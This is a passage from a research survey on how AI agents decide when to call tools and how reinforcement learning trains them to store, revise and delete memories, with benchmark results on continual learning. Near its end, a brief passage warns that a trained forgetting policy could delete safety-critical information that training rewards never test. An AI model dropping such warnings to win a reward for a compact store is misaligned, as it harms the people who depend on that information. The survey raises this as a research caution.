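Models make both mistakes in practice. Zeng and colleagues gave models a Python interpreter and looked at school maths problems that each model could solve at least half the time without it. Access to the tool lowered Gemini 3's accuracy on these problems from 98.0% to 86.5%, and GPT-5.2's from 99.3% to 95.0%. GPT-5.2 made only about one call per ten problems, so the calls could explain its whole loss only if over 40% of them led to a wrong answer. Perhaps having the tool available changed how it worked. Qwen3-8B, a smaller model, did roughly the reverse of what the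 rule recommends. It averaged 2.2 calls on problems that it solved more than 90% of the time without the tool, yet often made none on problems that it almost never solved.

Prompting doesn't easily correct this. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) told older Qwen3 and Llama models that tools were expensive and should be used sparingly. Qwen3-4B lost 17 points of accuracy per call saved on easy tasks and 42 on hard ones, where it needed the tools.

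Sun and colleagues then trained a linear classifier on the model's internal activations, recorded before it wrote its first word. Given one task that needed a tool and one that didn't, the classifier ranked them correctly 89% to 96% of the time, depending on the model. It did nearly as well among tasks of similar difficulty, so it wasn't just detecting difficulty. The models apparently contained the relevant information but didn't use it. When Sun and colleagues used the classifier to choose the opening sentence of each reply ("I can solve this directly…"), tool calls fell by 38% and accuracy by only 1.7%. This suggests that training should be able to fix overuse.

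### Training with a price on calls

Zeng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a reward based only on outcomes, and its tool calls rose from 2.2 to 6.8 per problem. They then continued training with a penalty of 0.05 for each call in a correct run. Across three maths tests, calls fell from 5.1 to 1.7 per problem, and accuracy fell by about one point. A 32-billion-parameter model went from 2.8 calls to 1.1 with no loss of accuracy.

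The penalty for tool calls is hard to set. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that a heavy penalty early in training can stop a model from exploring its tools, so that it learns to avoid them altogether. *CARE-PO* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports such a collapse in a 27-billion-parameter model trained with an earlier method, OTC-PO. After 300 steps, the model was making 0.01 calls per run. OTC-PO compares each run with the shortest correct run in its group, so the standard tightens as runs get shorter. Once every run in a group makes the same number of calls, group-relative training no longer provides a signal about which number is better. *Translate-R1* (2026) tests a safeguard that penalizes calls only on questions the model has answered correctly several times without the tool. In effect, this measures *p*_alone before applying the penalty.

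Ye and colleagues give each training task a fixed budget, which another model estimates in advance from a successful run. An extra call uses up a third of the budget on a three-call task but a tenth on a ten-call task. They also penalize the agent for relevant evidence it never found, so it can't avoid penalties by skipping every search.

On GAIA, a test of long tasks with several tools, the 27-billion-parameter model's success rate rose from 51.3% to 57.4%, while its calls per question fell from 10.7 to 5.2. A 9-billion-parameter version went from 8.3 calls to 3.4 with about the same success rate as before. More than half of the smaller model's reduction came from runs that had previously hit the limit of 20 calls, almost all of which had failed. Much of what it learned was therefore to avoid long, unproductive runs, which is useful but less subtle than judging whether each call is worth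 making.

On four sets of questions that Ye and colleagues had kept out of training, the 27-billion-parameter model made far fewer calls with no significant loss. The 9-billion-parameter model did worse on all four, falling from 75.8% to as low as 63.2% on one of them. Most of these questions need just two searches, so there were few unnecessary calls to cut, and the smaller model had learned to cut calls on tasks where unnecessary ones were common.

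The cost of a tool call also changes between deployments, and the model has to learn to respond to that too. Ye and colleagues put a "low" or "high" effort tag in the prompt and, during training, penalized each call more heavily under "low". This produced two usable settings from one set of weights. When the untrained 9-billion-parameter model was given the "low" tag, its success rate fell by 3.2 points and it saved only 1.25 calls per question. These results don't settle whether a model trained on a few penalty levels would respond sensibly to a new one.

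### Large and unfamiliar sets of tools

Even when the model chooses which tool to call, it relies on the harness for information about the tools. Many current agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting them. The harness collects each tool's name, description and input format and sends them to the model, which picks a tool and fills in the inputs, as *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (2026) explains. In early 2026, *MCP-Atlas* (2026) tested models in this arrangement on 1,000 tasks with real tools, and the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, passed 62.3%. It is hard to judge overuse from such scores because, as *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) points out, tool benchmarks mostly reward successful calls and seldom reward deciding not to call a tool.

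With hundreds of tools, the harness may also have to select which ones to show the model. In *TRACER* (2026), three of four models chose tools more accurately when the harness showed them 5 of the 128 tools instead of all of them. GPT-5.4's accuracy rose by 4.7 points. On a banking test, though, GPT-5.4 and Grok-4 did better with the full list.

Training helps a model select tools, but only from those it is shown. *Beyond Plain MCP* (2026) describes a small model trained to judge whether a task needs each candidate tool. With 42 tools in the catalogue, it selected every necessary tool in all 79 test tasks, up from 90% of tasks before training. It did so in 65% of tasks with 200 tools and 44% with 2,000, because an embedding search first cut the list to 30 candidates or fewer and often left out a necessary tool. An agent with a large store of notes has the same problem. *ToolSearcher* (2026)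 uses reinforcement learning to train the tool search itself. It beat the other methods at every library size, but every method's score fell as the library grew from 4,000 to 16,000 tools.

Good descriptions make these tests easier. *ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) gave 28 tools random names such as "fn_x9" and removed their descriptions, so an agent could learn what a tool did only by trying it. Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash completed all 20 episodes of five tasks each. GPT-5.4 completed 10% of the episodes, although it had completed all of them when the tools had their normal names. So by August 2026 some models could work out what unlabelled tools did through in-context learning alone. But the tools performed ordinary operations such as listing a directory, so this isn't evidence about wholly new kinds of tool. A test of finished models also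 can't show which part of their training produced this ability.

Toh and colleagues then reassigned a quarter of the names between tasks. The changes formed a loop, in which each affected tool took over the old name of another. An agent with a complete map could call the old name, see which tool responded, call that tool's old name, and repeat until it reached the right one. This takes at most six extra calls, against about 14 for a blind search. Over a whole episode, the expected total is about 17 extra calls. Gemini 3.1 Pro still completed 90% of its episodes, but it used about 70 extra calls in the ones it completed, mostly because it searched exhaustively. It did so partly because it had tried only about 21 of the 28 tools by the end of the first task, so its map had gaps. When Toh and colleagues combined the changing names with random timeouts and tight limits on steps, Sonnet 5 completed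 no episodes and Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 20%.

Giving Gemini 3.1 Pro a persistent file of notes about the tools raised that 20% to 50%. For the older Claude Sonnet 4.5, notes improved the completion rate when names changed but increased calls to out-of-date names from 2.4 to 2.8 per task, possibly because the model was slow to correct outdated entries.

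## Training experiments on what to store, revise and delete

An agent that consults its notes at the right moment still depends on what they contain. It also needs a way to decide what to write down, what to correct when facts change, and what to delete when it is no longer useful. These decisions are harder to train than searches because a search usually helps within the same task, while a note may help only in a later task, if at all. Since 2025, several groups have trained models to make these decisions, mostly with reinforcement learning. Their experiments are the most direct evidence on whether existing methods can produce an agent that manages its own memory.

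### Memory-R1 and the two dogs

In *Memory-R1*, Yan, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained two models, a memory manager that maintains the store and an answer agent that reads it. They used LoCoMo, a set of multi-session conversations of about 600 turns (26,000 tokens) each, with questions about what the speakers said.

After each turn, a language model extracts any new fact, and a search retrieves the stored entries closest to it. The manager then chooses among ADD, UPDATE, DELETE and NOOP, which changes nothing. When a question arrives, a search retrieves 60 entries, and the answer agent selects the relevant ones before it replies.

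In one conversation, Andrew mentions that he has adopted a dog named Buddy and later talks about another new dog, Scout. The untrained manager treated this as a contradiction, so it deleted two entries about Buddy and added one about Scout. The trained manager issued a single UPDATE recording that Andrew adopted Buddy and later Scout. Only the trained manager's store supports the right answer to how many dogs Andrew has.

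The manager gets only an outcome reward, as Search-R1 did, when the answer agent's reply exactly matches the reference answer. It is not told that UPDATE was correct. The answer agent's weights stay frozen during this stage, so the manager can earn more only by improving the store. An ADD would probably have earned the same reward here, since the store would then contain both dogs. The reward favours useful stores, even if they are untidy or slightly inaccurate. In another conversation, about a woman's allergies, the trained manager kept several facts that the untrained one deleted, but its merged entry wrongly lists cockroaches as reptiles.

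Yan and colleagues trained on 152 questions and tested on 1,307. In the table, word overlap (F1) measures how closely the words of each answer match those of the reference answer, and "judged" is the percentage of answers that another language model accepted as correct. Mem0 is a memory system in which a prompted model chooses among the same four operations.

| | Llama 3.1 8B, overlap | Llama, judged | Qwen2.5 7B, overlap | Qwen, judged |
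|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mem0 | 30.4 | 45.7 | 30.6 | 53.3 |
| Trained to imitate GPT-5 | 42.8 | 58.8 | 39.5 | 61.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 45.0 | 62.7 | 43.1 | 61.5 |

The system improved greatly on Mem0 after training on only 152 questions. But a version trained to imitate GPT-5 got most of the same improvement, 12.4 of the 14.6 points of overlap for Llama. Reinforcement learning therefore added only a little when a stronger model was available to imitate. It matters more for training the strongest model, which has no better model to imitate.

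Part of the improvement also came from reading the store better. Judged accuracy was 62.7% with a trained answer agent and 47.8% with an untrained one. Some of the improvement may only reflect shorter answers, because a reward for exact matches teaches a model to answer as briefly as the reference does. In a separate comparison across model sizes, training raised the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's overlap score from 29.4 to 41.3, but its judged accuracy stayed at about 58%. The 14-billion-parameter model improved on both measures, with judged accuracy rising from 50.8% to 63.5%.

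### How a good note gets a bad grade

The algorithm behind the best Llama result is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which most of the later experiments also use in some form. The model makes several attempts from the same starting point, and the algorithm compares each attempt's reward with those of the others:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Here *r_i* is the reward for attempt *i*, and *A_i* is its advantage. Training makes the actions in an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose four attempts earn 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. If all four earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group provides no signal. This happens often, since a model that succeeds 95% of the time will succeed in all of eight attempts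 about two thirds of the time.

In Memory-R1, the attempts in a group are alternative operations on the same new fact, and each training example attaches questions to the turn that contained that fact. The reward therefore measures the operation fairly directly. But if a longer job contains dozens of memory operations and the only reward comes at the end, they all receive the same advantage.

Suppose the four attempts above are long coding jobs. In the third, the agent writes a correct note about the stale cache, then fails because of an unrelated mistake. The note gets −1, so training makes such notes less likely. In the second, the agent writes nothing about the cache and happens to succeed, so the omission gets +1.

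These errors average out over enough attempts, because good notes turn up more often in successful attempts than in failed ones. But this can take many attempts, each of which is an entire job. If a good note raises the chance of success from 50% to 60%, it takes about 200 attempts with the note and 200 without before the difference in success rates is twice its standard error.

Fei, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Hy-Memory-30B-A3B*, add that most writes in a long conversation never come up in a question, so the model gets no evidence about them. Every write also changes the store that later writes must work with. *Memory-R2* (2026) addresses this second problem in conversations that span several sessions. If one attempt saved Buddy and another didn't, the two managers have different stores when Scout appears, so comparing their next operations is no longer fair. *Memory-R2* combines comparisons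 over the whole history with more local ones.

### Short training texts, long test texts

Even crude credit assignment can work surprisingly well. *MemAgent* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters to read long documents using a context window of only 8,000 tokens. The model reads 5,000 tokens and writes a memory of up to 1,024 tokens, then reads the next 5,000 alongside that memory and overwrites the memory. After the last piece, it answers a question from the memory alone.

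Training again uses only an outcome reward, and every overwrite in an attempt gets the same advantage. Yu, Chen and colleagues subtract the group's mean reward but don't divide by the standard deviation, so the four attempts above would get +0.5, +0.5, −0.5 and −0.5.

Training used documents of about 60,000 tokens, which take 12 overwrites, and testing used documents of up to 3.5 million tokens, which take 700. On questions that require facts from more than one passage, the 14-billion-parameter model scored 80.5% at 7,000 tokens and 71.1% at 3.5 million. A Qwen2.5 model of the same size, built for million-token windows, fell from 60.2% at 7,000 tokens to zero at 896,000. The overwriting loop alone doesn't explain the difference, because a model that used the loop without reinforcement learning also became substantially less accurate as documents got longer.

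This is a strong result, but the model has the question in its context window while it reads, so it can keep what is relevant and discard the rest. A coding agent deciding what to store in week one doesn't know which error will appear in week two.

In *Mem-α* (Wang, Takanobu and colleagues, 2025), Qwen3-4B reads a stream of conversations, stories and labelled examples, and the questions come only afterwards. The model stores a summary of up to 512 tokens, a list of facts and a list of dated events. It can insert, update and delete entries in the two lists, but it has to rewrite the whole summary to change it. A separate, frozen model with 32 billion parameters answers the questions.

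Mem-α was trained on inputs of up to 30,000 tokens and tested on inputs of up to 474,000. Its average score on MemoryAgentBench, a collection of memory tests, was 0.592. Searching the original text by keyword scored 0.502, and giving the 32-billion-parameter model as much text as fit in its 32,000-token window scored 0.461. MemAgent scored 0.198 without its usual advance access to the questions, though its memory also held under 1,000 tokens, compared with an average of 129,000 for Mem-α.

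On the validation sets, Qwen3-4B used the same three-part store before and after training, so the rise in its score from 0.389 to 0.642 isolates the effect of training. GPT-4.1 mini, with the same store but no such training, scored 0.517. The untrained Qwen3-4B left its summary empty in one example and squeezed several topics into a single entry. Training taught it to write fuller and better organised notes. But keyword search over the original text still scored higher than written notes on questions about long chat histories, 0.581 to 0.520.

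### Rewards for single writes

*Agentic Memory*, by Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), trains one model to manage both its stored notes and its context window. Their system, AgeMem, lets the model store, retrieve, update, summarise and discard information. Discarding has separate tools for stored notes and for text in the context window, so the model has six tools in all.

Each training run has three stages. The model first has a casual conversation that contains useful facts, and may store some of them. The harness then clears the context window but keeps the store, and sends the model irrelevant messages, which it should filter out or summarise. Finally, the model gets a question that it can answer only with facts from the first stage. If the harness didn't clear the window, the model could answer from the old conversation and would have no reason to use the store.

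AgeMem beat other memory systems on five long-task benchmarks with several base models. According to Du, the trained agent also learned to summarise intermediate results before its context filled up, and to discard entries that nearly duplicated others. Yu, Yao and colleagues trained AgeMem with an algorithm they call "step-wise" GRPO, although it computes one advantage from the final reward and copies it to every earlier step. The total reward includes terms for memory quality and penalties for redundant storage, but a good note in a failed run can still get a negative advantage.

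Mem-α goes a step further by scoring each write separately. The reward for the writes after chunk *t* of the input is

$$r_t = r_1 + r_{2,t} + \beta r_3 + \gamma r_{4,t}$$

The term *r*₁ is the accuracy of the final answers, and *r*₃ rewards a compact store. Both are the same for every chunk. The term *r*₂,ₜ is the share of operations at this chunk that ran without error, and *r*₄,ₜ is the share that a judging model considered valid. The constants β and γ weight the compactness and validity terms.

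When Wang and colleagues removed the judge's reward for the content of individual writes by lowering γ from 0.1 to 0, the score fell from 0.642 to 0.543. About 60% of the improvement over the untrained model's 0.389 remained, although they call the loss catastrophic. The weight on compactness also had to stay small. Raising it from 0.05 to 0.4 cut the score to 0.509, and the model kept less than half as much text.

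A more direct way to grade a note is to ask a question it should answer. *Fine-Mem* (2026) does this after each chunk of input, and also passes part of the final reward back to the steps that supplied the evidence. In the example of the four coding jobs, the final rewards were 1, 1, 0 and 0. If the first and third agents wrote down the cache fix, a question about it gives the four writing steps rewards of 1, 0, 1 and 0, so their advantages are +1, −1, +1 and −1. The third agent's note now gets a positive grade even though its job failed, and the second agent's omission gets a negative one even though its job succeeded.

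Fei and colleagues at Tencent built the most thorough version. They divide conversations into chunks of about ten turns and make eight attempts at updating the store over up to five consecutive chunks, each starting from a copy of the same store. A frozen model then answers two sorts of questions. Some test whether facts from one chunk are still recoverable. Others need facts from several chunks, and a list of the facts behind each answer shows which chunks deserve credit. The algorithm compares the eight attempts chunk by chunk, so one attempt can get a positive advantage for the second chunk and a negative one for the third. The next group of chunks starts from the best of the eight stores, which limits how far the stores can drift apart.

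They deliberately froze the answering model. If it is trained together with the model that writes to the store, as in some earlier systems, answers may improve because the answering model gets better at reading a store that is still incomplete.

This training requires a lot of preparation. Before reinforcement learning, a larger model grades the student's own output token by token, because otherwise the student would waste many attempts on malformed commands. Another model has to write questions, reference facts and scoring rules for every chunk. Fei and colleagues found that this annotator did better with the facts from the two preceding chunks than with the full history, which took 33 times as many input tokens and produced vaguer facts. They also had to penalise excessive storage, since a model rewarded only for recoverable facts scores highest by saving everything.

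A subtler drawback is that rewards based on questions about single chunks train the agent to store what the annotator expected to be useful, rather than what turns out to be useful for the final answer. If the annotator never asks about build caches, the extra reward doesn't encourage the agent to keep that note.

Assigning credit by rules takes less compute than assigning it by questions. *SWE-MeM* (2026), which trains coding agents to compress their own context, ignores malformed tool calls in successful attempts when it updates the model, as well as memory operations that compressed too little text or came too late. This mostly removes undeserved credit. It does less to protect good steps in failed attempts from blame, although if a run overflows the context window without ever using the memory tools, only its last stretch counts. *MemReader* (2026) also scores the content of each operation,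 checking whether what the model stored is correct, complete and free of invented details.

The problem gets worse when several models share the work. *Tree-based Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Memory System* (2026) points out that when one model extracts facts, another edits the store and a third searches it, a shared reward can't show which model needs to improve.

### Learning to maintain a store during use

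The systems described so far all learn before release and then keep their weights fixed. MemCon, which Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Memory as a Controlled Process*, learns while the agent works but leaves the language model unchanged. It places a small controller between the model and an existing memory system. The controller chooses among nine actions, including retrieving at several depths, searching again with different wording, reusing a plan that worked before, consolidating memories, forgetting them, and doing nothing.

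The controller is a table. Its rows describe situations with a few features, such as the type of goal, the size of the store and whether the agent has just repeated itself. For each situation *s* and action *a*, the table holds a value *Q*, an estimate of how well that action has worked there. The controller picks the action with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N_a(s)}}$$

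where *N*(*s*) counts all decisions in that situation, *N_a*(*s*) counts those that chose action *a*, and *c* sets how strongly the controller favours actions it has seldom tried. Suppose *c* is 1.4 and the controller has made 100 decisions in some situation. An action with *Q* = 0.5 that it has tried 50 times scores about 0.92. One with *Q* = 0.2 that it has tried four times scores about 1.70, so the controller tries that one again. After each task, the values move towards a reward for success and speed, with more credit for decisions near the end of the task. None of this takes an extra call to the language model.

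Jiang and colleagues added the controller to G-Memory, which stores past experience as a graph, and used GPT-4.1 mini as the agent. They tested it in three harnesses on household tasks in a text-based simulator, planning puzzles, science experiments and three question sets. The average success rate rose by 2.6 to 4.2 percentage points over G-Memory alone, and the agent read 10.9% to 24.1% fewer tokens. On the household tasks in one harness, success rose from 59.7% to 67.9%. The learned choices produced 5.2 of those 8.2 points, and hand-written additions for plans and two-part goals produced the rest.

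A stream of 400 tasks shows what consolidation and forgetting contribute. Each figure is the success rate in a block of 100 tasks.

| Tasks | Fixed memory rules | Controller that can't consolidate or forget | Full controller |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1–100 | 44% | 47% | 46% |
| 101–200 | 48% | 55% | 56% |
| 201–300 | 47% | 57% | 61% |
| 301–400 | 45% | 56% | 64% |

Maintenance lowered the agent's success rate by one point at first but raised it by eight points by the end, so a test of 100 tasks would have suggested that maintenance was useless. With fixed rules, the store held 412 derived rules after 400 tasks, and the agent was hardly more successful than at the start. The full controller kept 176, and its searches returned relevant entries much more often.

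This is reinforcement learning after release, but θ stays fixed because the controller that learns is part of the harness. The learning is also modest, since the controller can choose to consolidate but the underlying memory system determines what consolidation does to the text.

The credit problem also arises across tasks. Training credits a consolidation only for the current task, although its benefits come in later ones. When Jiang and colleagues spread the credit over subsequent tasks, overall success rose only from 56.8% to 57.3%. Crediting just the current task was apparently good enough for a model with nine actions to choose from, but it may not be for one that has to choose the words of each note.

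### How far the results carry

These experiments changed the weights of models that are small by the standards of 2026. Memory-R1 used models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and Tencent's writer has 30 billion, of which only about 3 billion are active at a time. Leading models might gain less from such training if they already write good notes when prompted. Fei and colleagues' trained writer averaged 55.49% across four memory systems on samples of the benchmarks, while Claude Opus 5, which simply followed the prompts, averaged 54.62%. A gap of less than a point could easily be noise. Training can therefore bring a compact model up to the level of a leading one at this job, but the leading general-purpose model did about as well without any training for these particular systems.

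Better memory control can still improve results with a leading model. With the newer GPT-6 Luna as the agent, MemCon raised average success in one harness from 60.9% with G-Memory alone to 69.3%. The best of the other memory systems reached 65.4%. The model's weights stayed frozen, so this is evidence about managing its memory from outside and doesn't show what training the weights would add.

Most of the trained writers learned from questions about conversations or documents, which can test a note within seconds. Some work now uses longer tasks. SWE-MeM trains on real coding problems, and *MemPO* (2026) gives memory its own share of credit in tasks that take many rounds of tool use. Both focus mainly on what to keep during one long task. It is harder to train an agent to write notes that help a different session a week later, and AgeMem's three-stage runs only imitate that situation in compressed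 form.

The benefits of training transfer to new material, but unevenly. Yan and colleagues took models trained only on LoCoMo and tested them on LongMemEval, another set of questions about past conversations. Llama's judged accuracy rose from 44.2% to 55.4%. Qwen's rose from 53.2% to 57.8% with GRPO, but fell to 47.4% with PPO, an older algorithm that had worked on LoCoMo. Tencent's writer also came first on a memory system it had never used in training. This is better evidence of transfer, because the writer had to follow unfamiliar instructions and formats.

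MemCon's controller transferred better when it could keep learning. Jiang and colleagues trained it on household tasks, froze it and moved it to science experiments, where it scored 35%, compared with 34% for G-Memory alone and 38% for a controller trained there from scratch. When the transferred controller kept learning, it reached 39% and stabilized in half as many tasks. Some of what it had learned was evidently general, such as searching again when stuck.

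There is less evidence on revision than on storage. The dogs example is about recognising that two facts are compatible, but when a fact has changed, the manager has to replace the old version. With GRPO, Llama's score on the LongMemEval questions that test this rose only from 51.3% to 52.6%, while its score on questions that combine several sessions rose from 33.1% to 57.9%. Qwen gained more on changed facts, from 59.0% to 65.4%. Wang and colleagues left contradictory information out of Mem-α's training and tests because they considered the available tests too artificial. Tencent's training questions include outdated facts, so later systems may do better.

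Forgetting is the riskiest of these skills to train this way. Du cautions that a learned policy could delete safety-critical information, and that a model's choice of memory operation is hard to explain. A safety warning that matters once a year will seldom come up in training questions, so deleting it does not lower the model's reward, and slightly raises it if the reward favours a compact store.

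## Benchmarks that test whether agents improve with experience

Most of the tests so far measure whether an agent calls the right tool or can recover a fact it stored. An agent could pass them all without getting any faster at fixing build errors. In 2026, several groups published benchmarks that test whether experience makes an agent better at its work.

### Why a high score doesn't show learning

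An ordinary benchmark gives a model unrelated problems, resets it before each one, and reports the share it solved. In a talk published as Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* (2026), Parth Asawa, a doctoral student at UC Berkeley, compared this to watching a person do one job after another while pretending that they forget everything in between.

Running the same problems one after another doesn't fix this, because they have too little in common. Asawa gives the example of AIME, a mathematics competition in which solving the first problem hardly helps with the second. Even if the problems are related, the later ones may be harder, which can hide improvement. In *Continual-ARC*, Lenton, Arif and Mahmood (2026) gave recurring types of puzzle to agents that kept no memory from one puzzle to the next. These agents used 3 to 16 percentage points more of their budget when a type of puzzle came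 back than when they first met it. The agents hadn't got worse, so the later puzzles must have been harder, and an agent that used the same share of its budget both times would have learned something.

The remedy is to measure gain instead. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, compute it for each problem *t* in a sequence:

$$g_t = r_t^{\text{kept}} - r_t^{\text{wiped}}$$

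where *r* is the reward for that problem, with the agent's state either kept from earlier problems or wiped. The difficulty of the problem affects both terms, and so does whatever the model could do beforehand, so what remains is the effect of the accumulated state. Tasks score rewards on different scales, so Asawa and colleagues also divide by the room for improvement:

$$\hat{g} = \frac{\bar{r}^{\,\text{kept}} - \bar{r}^{\,\text{wiped}}}{r_{\max} - \bar{r}^{\,\text{wiped}}}$$

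The bars mark averages over the sequence, and *r*_max is the highest possible average reward. For example, one task asks 40 questions about an unfamiliar database. A right answer earns 1 point minus the fraction of its 15 permitted queries that the agent used, and a wrong answer earns nothing. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, earned 8.20 of 40 possible points with its state wiped and 22.05 when it kept its state. The gain of 13.85 points is 43.6% of the 31.80 points it missed with its state wiped.

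A system can also show a large gain because it started out badly. On a task about patient survival, Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had the highest gain and the lowest reward of the 12 systems tested. Its estimates without the notes were so poor that even the improved ones were worse than repeating the study's overall average. For this reason, Asawa and colleagues report reward and cost alongside gain.

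### Six tasks with something to discover

Continual Learning Bench has 301 problems, or instances, in six tasks. The instances in each task share a hidden structure that isn't explained in any of them and that a model shouldn't know from its training.

| Task | Instances | What an agent can carry over |
|---|---:|---|
| Fixing bugs in two open-source Python projects | 19 | Where the relevant code is and how to run the tests |
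| Mapping radio transmitters from repeated scans | 90 | Transmitters that are silent in the current scan |
| Estimating survival from clinical studies | 20 | Risk factors that each study records differently |
| Answering questions about a product database | 40 | Table names and data formats |
| Playing poker | 120 | The fixed habits of three kinds of opponent |
| Forecasting furniture sales | 12 | Growth rates and price effects across three shops |

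In the database, for example, electronics prices are in cents and other prices are in dollars. An agent that works this out early can use fewer queries on later questions. The disease in the survival task is fictional, so a model can't have read about it. Two or three experts in each field checked that the work was realistic and that experience should help.

Asawa and colleagues tested five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google with several kinds of memory. The simplest, plain in-context learning, keeps the whole history in the context window. With the notepad, the model rewrites structured notes each turn, and the harness adds them to the next prompt. Mem0 retrieves its ten most relevant memories, and ACE updates a "playbook" after each instance. Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, each ran as one long conversation with compaction. The table gives normalised percentages for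 the two models tested with the most kinds of memory. Reward is relative to GPT-5.4 with no accumulated experience.

| Model and memory | Reward | Gain | Cost per run |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sonnet 4.6, plain context | 22.3 | 25.4 | $30 |
| Sonnet 4.6, Claude Code | 19.0 | 23.9 | $39 |
| Sonnet 4.6, notepad | 3.5 | 18.2 | $32 |
| GPT-5.4, plain context | 20.1 | 20.1 | $18 |
| GPT-5.4, Mem0 | 15.1 | 20.2 | $18 |
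| GPT-5.4, Codex | 6.6 | 14.6 | $27 |
| GPT-5.4, ACE | 4.6 | 8.6 | $63 |
| GPT-5.4, notepad | 8.0 | 7.8 | $14 |

Plain context earned the highest reward with both models, so Asawa and colleagues conclude that it outperforms dedicated memory systems. That conclusion is a little too strong for gain. With GPT-5.4, Mem0 and plain context were level on gain, and Mem0 gained more on three of the six tasks. The margins of error are also wide, at about nine points for GPT-5.4 with plain context. It is safer to conclude that elaborate memory systems brought no reliable advantage, and that ACE cost more than three times as much as plain context for less than half the gain.

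The averages also hide large differences between tasks. The formula gives the top system a gain of about 71% on sales forecasting, roughly a quarter on the radio, database and bug-fixing tasks, 7% on survival and 3% on poker. Sales forecasting may be the easiest task to improve on because the agent sees only one shop's sales for the past year, so an agent that simply saves the old files has more data to work with. Agents are never told how well they did on the survival task, which may be partly why no system learned much from it.

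In poker, experience made five of the 12 systems worse. Sonnet 4.6 won 317 big blinds (the standard opening bet) over 120 hands when it started each hand afresh, but only 115 when it kept a notepad.

These results are for older models. In late November 2026, Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* leaderboard still listed only the original 12 systems, although the same site ranked Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra on other benchmarks. (Anthropic has since used the benchmark in its own experiments on agent memory.) The leaderboard's figures also differ somewhat from the paper's. On the leaderboard, Mem0's gain with GPT-5.4 is 22.4%, compared with 18.9% for plain context, and Claude Code is level with plain context for Sonnet 4.6.

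Asawa wants scores to rise only when systems learn better, not just because the model is stronger. That may be hard to achieve, since a stronger model may also learn better from its context. Among the original systems, though, Claude Opus 4.7 gained 19.5% from plain context, while the smaller Sonnet 4.6 gained 25.4%. These results can't yet be compared with human performance. Snorkel AI, which helped develop the benchmark, is still measuring how people do on some of the tasks.

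### Beliefs that agents keep too long or drop too soon

Halfway through the database task, a migration changes some of the tables. A new column holds the updated electronics prices, but the old column remains, so an agent that relies on what it learned earlier gets a plausible but wrong answer. The agent receives a notice about the migration and feedback when its answers are wrong. Even so, Asawa and colleagues found that leading systems often held on to early, incorrect beliefs.

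Asawa was asked why a coding agent that can edit its own memory would do worse than plain context. He suggested that a model may be too confident in what it has already written to a file, which makes the file harder to revise. He called this an intuition and said he would have to study specific failures to be sure. It fits the earlier tool-naming experiment, in which notes led Claude Sonnet 4.5 to call out-of-date tool names more often.

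The opposite mistake is just as damaging. In the sales task, where the underlying growth rates never change, one agent scored 0.945 and decided it had forecast too many king-size bed frames for New York. It flattened its forecast to about 228 a year. When its next score was 0.936, it decided it had forecast too few and predicted 321 for 2036, rising to 580 by 2040. The agent raised its 2036 forecast by 41% after a score that covered 75 forecasts fell by 0.009.

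Another agent failed to use what it had learned from earlier studies in the survival task. It had seen studies that recorded family history, cognitive scores and a relevant protein. The fifteenth study recorded none of these, so the agent concluded that 28 of the 36 patient groups it had to assess belonged to some other study. It gave all 28 the same three survival estimates and earned almost no reward.

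Asawa and colleagues also split the gain in two. *Stability* is the gain on the first instance after conditions change, when the agent can rely only on older experience. *Plasticity* is the gain on the remaining instances, after some feedback on the new conditions. Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had the most stability but adapted less well to new information. Plain context and Claude Code had the most plasticity. GPT-5.4 with plain context had almost no stability, so nearly all its gain came from repeated exposure to the same conditions. These estimates are rough because conditions change only a few times. Poker, for example, has only five stages, so its stability score depends on at most five of the 120 hands in each run.

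### Controlling how tasks relate

A memory system can also look useless because the tasks give it nothing to reuse. In *AGENTCL*, Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) test this with two kinds of task sequence. A *compositional* stream is designed so that earlier solutions, evidence or ways of working are useful in later tasks. For example, a function written for one programming problem is a component of another. A *naive* stream doesn't guarantee this kind of reuse. The tasks cover coding, research and language reasoning, and the agents' weights stay fixed.

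An agent works through a stream of tasks twice, then attempts tasks that weren't in the stream. The first pass tests plasticity, which is how well the agent uses fresh experience. The second pass tests stability, because by then the agent's memory also holds everything from the rest of the stream. The new tasks test generalisation.

Different memory designs performed much alike on naive streams, which are made of loosely related tasks. Compositional streams separated them more clearly, at least on plasticity. Naive streams can therefore hide real differences between memory systems, and some reports that memory doesn't help may reflect the choice of tasks. But memory often helped little on naive streams and new tasks, and sometimes made agents worse. The best average on two sets of coding problems was 66.7% on the first pass and 64.6% on the second, although a second attempt at the same problems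 should be easier.

Shu and colleagues conclude that memory systems have to balance plasticity against stable reuse. An agent that stores and retrieves freely benefits when the next task resembles the last, but it also retrieves lessons that don't apply. Their method, MemProbe, stores past interactions, insights and skills, and filters out unreliable experiences before consolidation.

*Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) measures the damage from misapplied lessons more directly. A coding agent worked through 12 rounds of repairs in which several families of problem recurred. Restricting retrieval to lessons from the same family raised its average performance from 0.713 to 0.816 without changing the stored lessons. Over 27 further streams, this design beat an agent that never updated its memory by 0.055 and one with a single shared memory by 0.063, so the shared-memory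 agent did slightly worse than the one that never updated.

### Puzzles that come back

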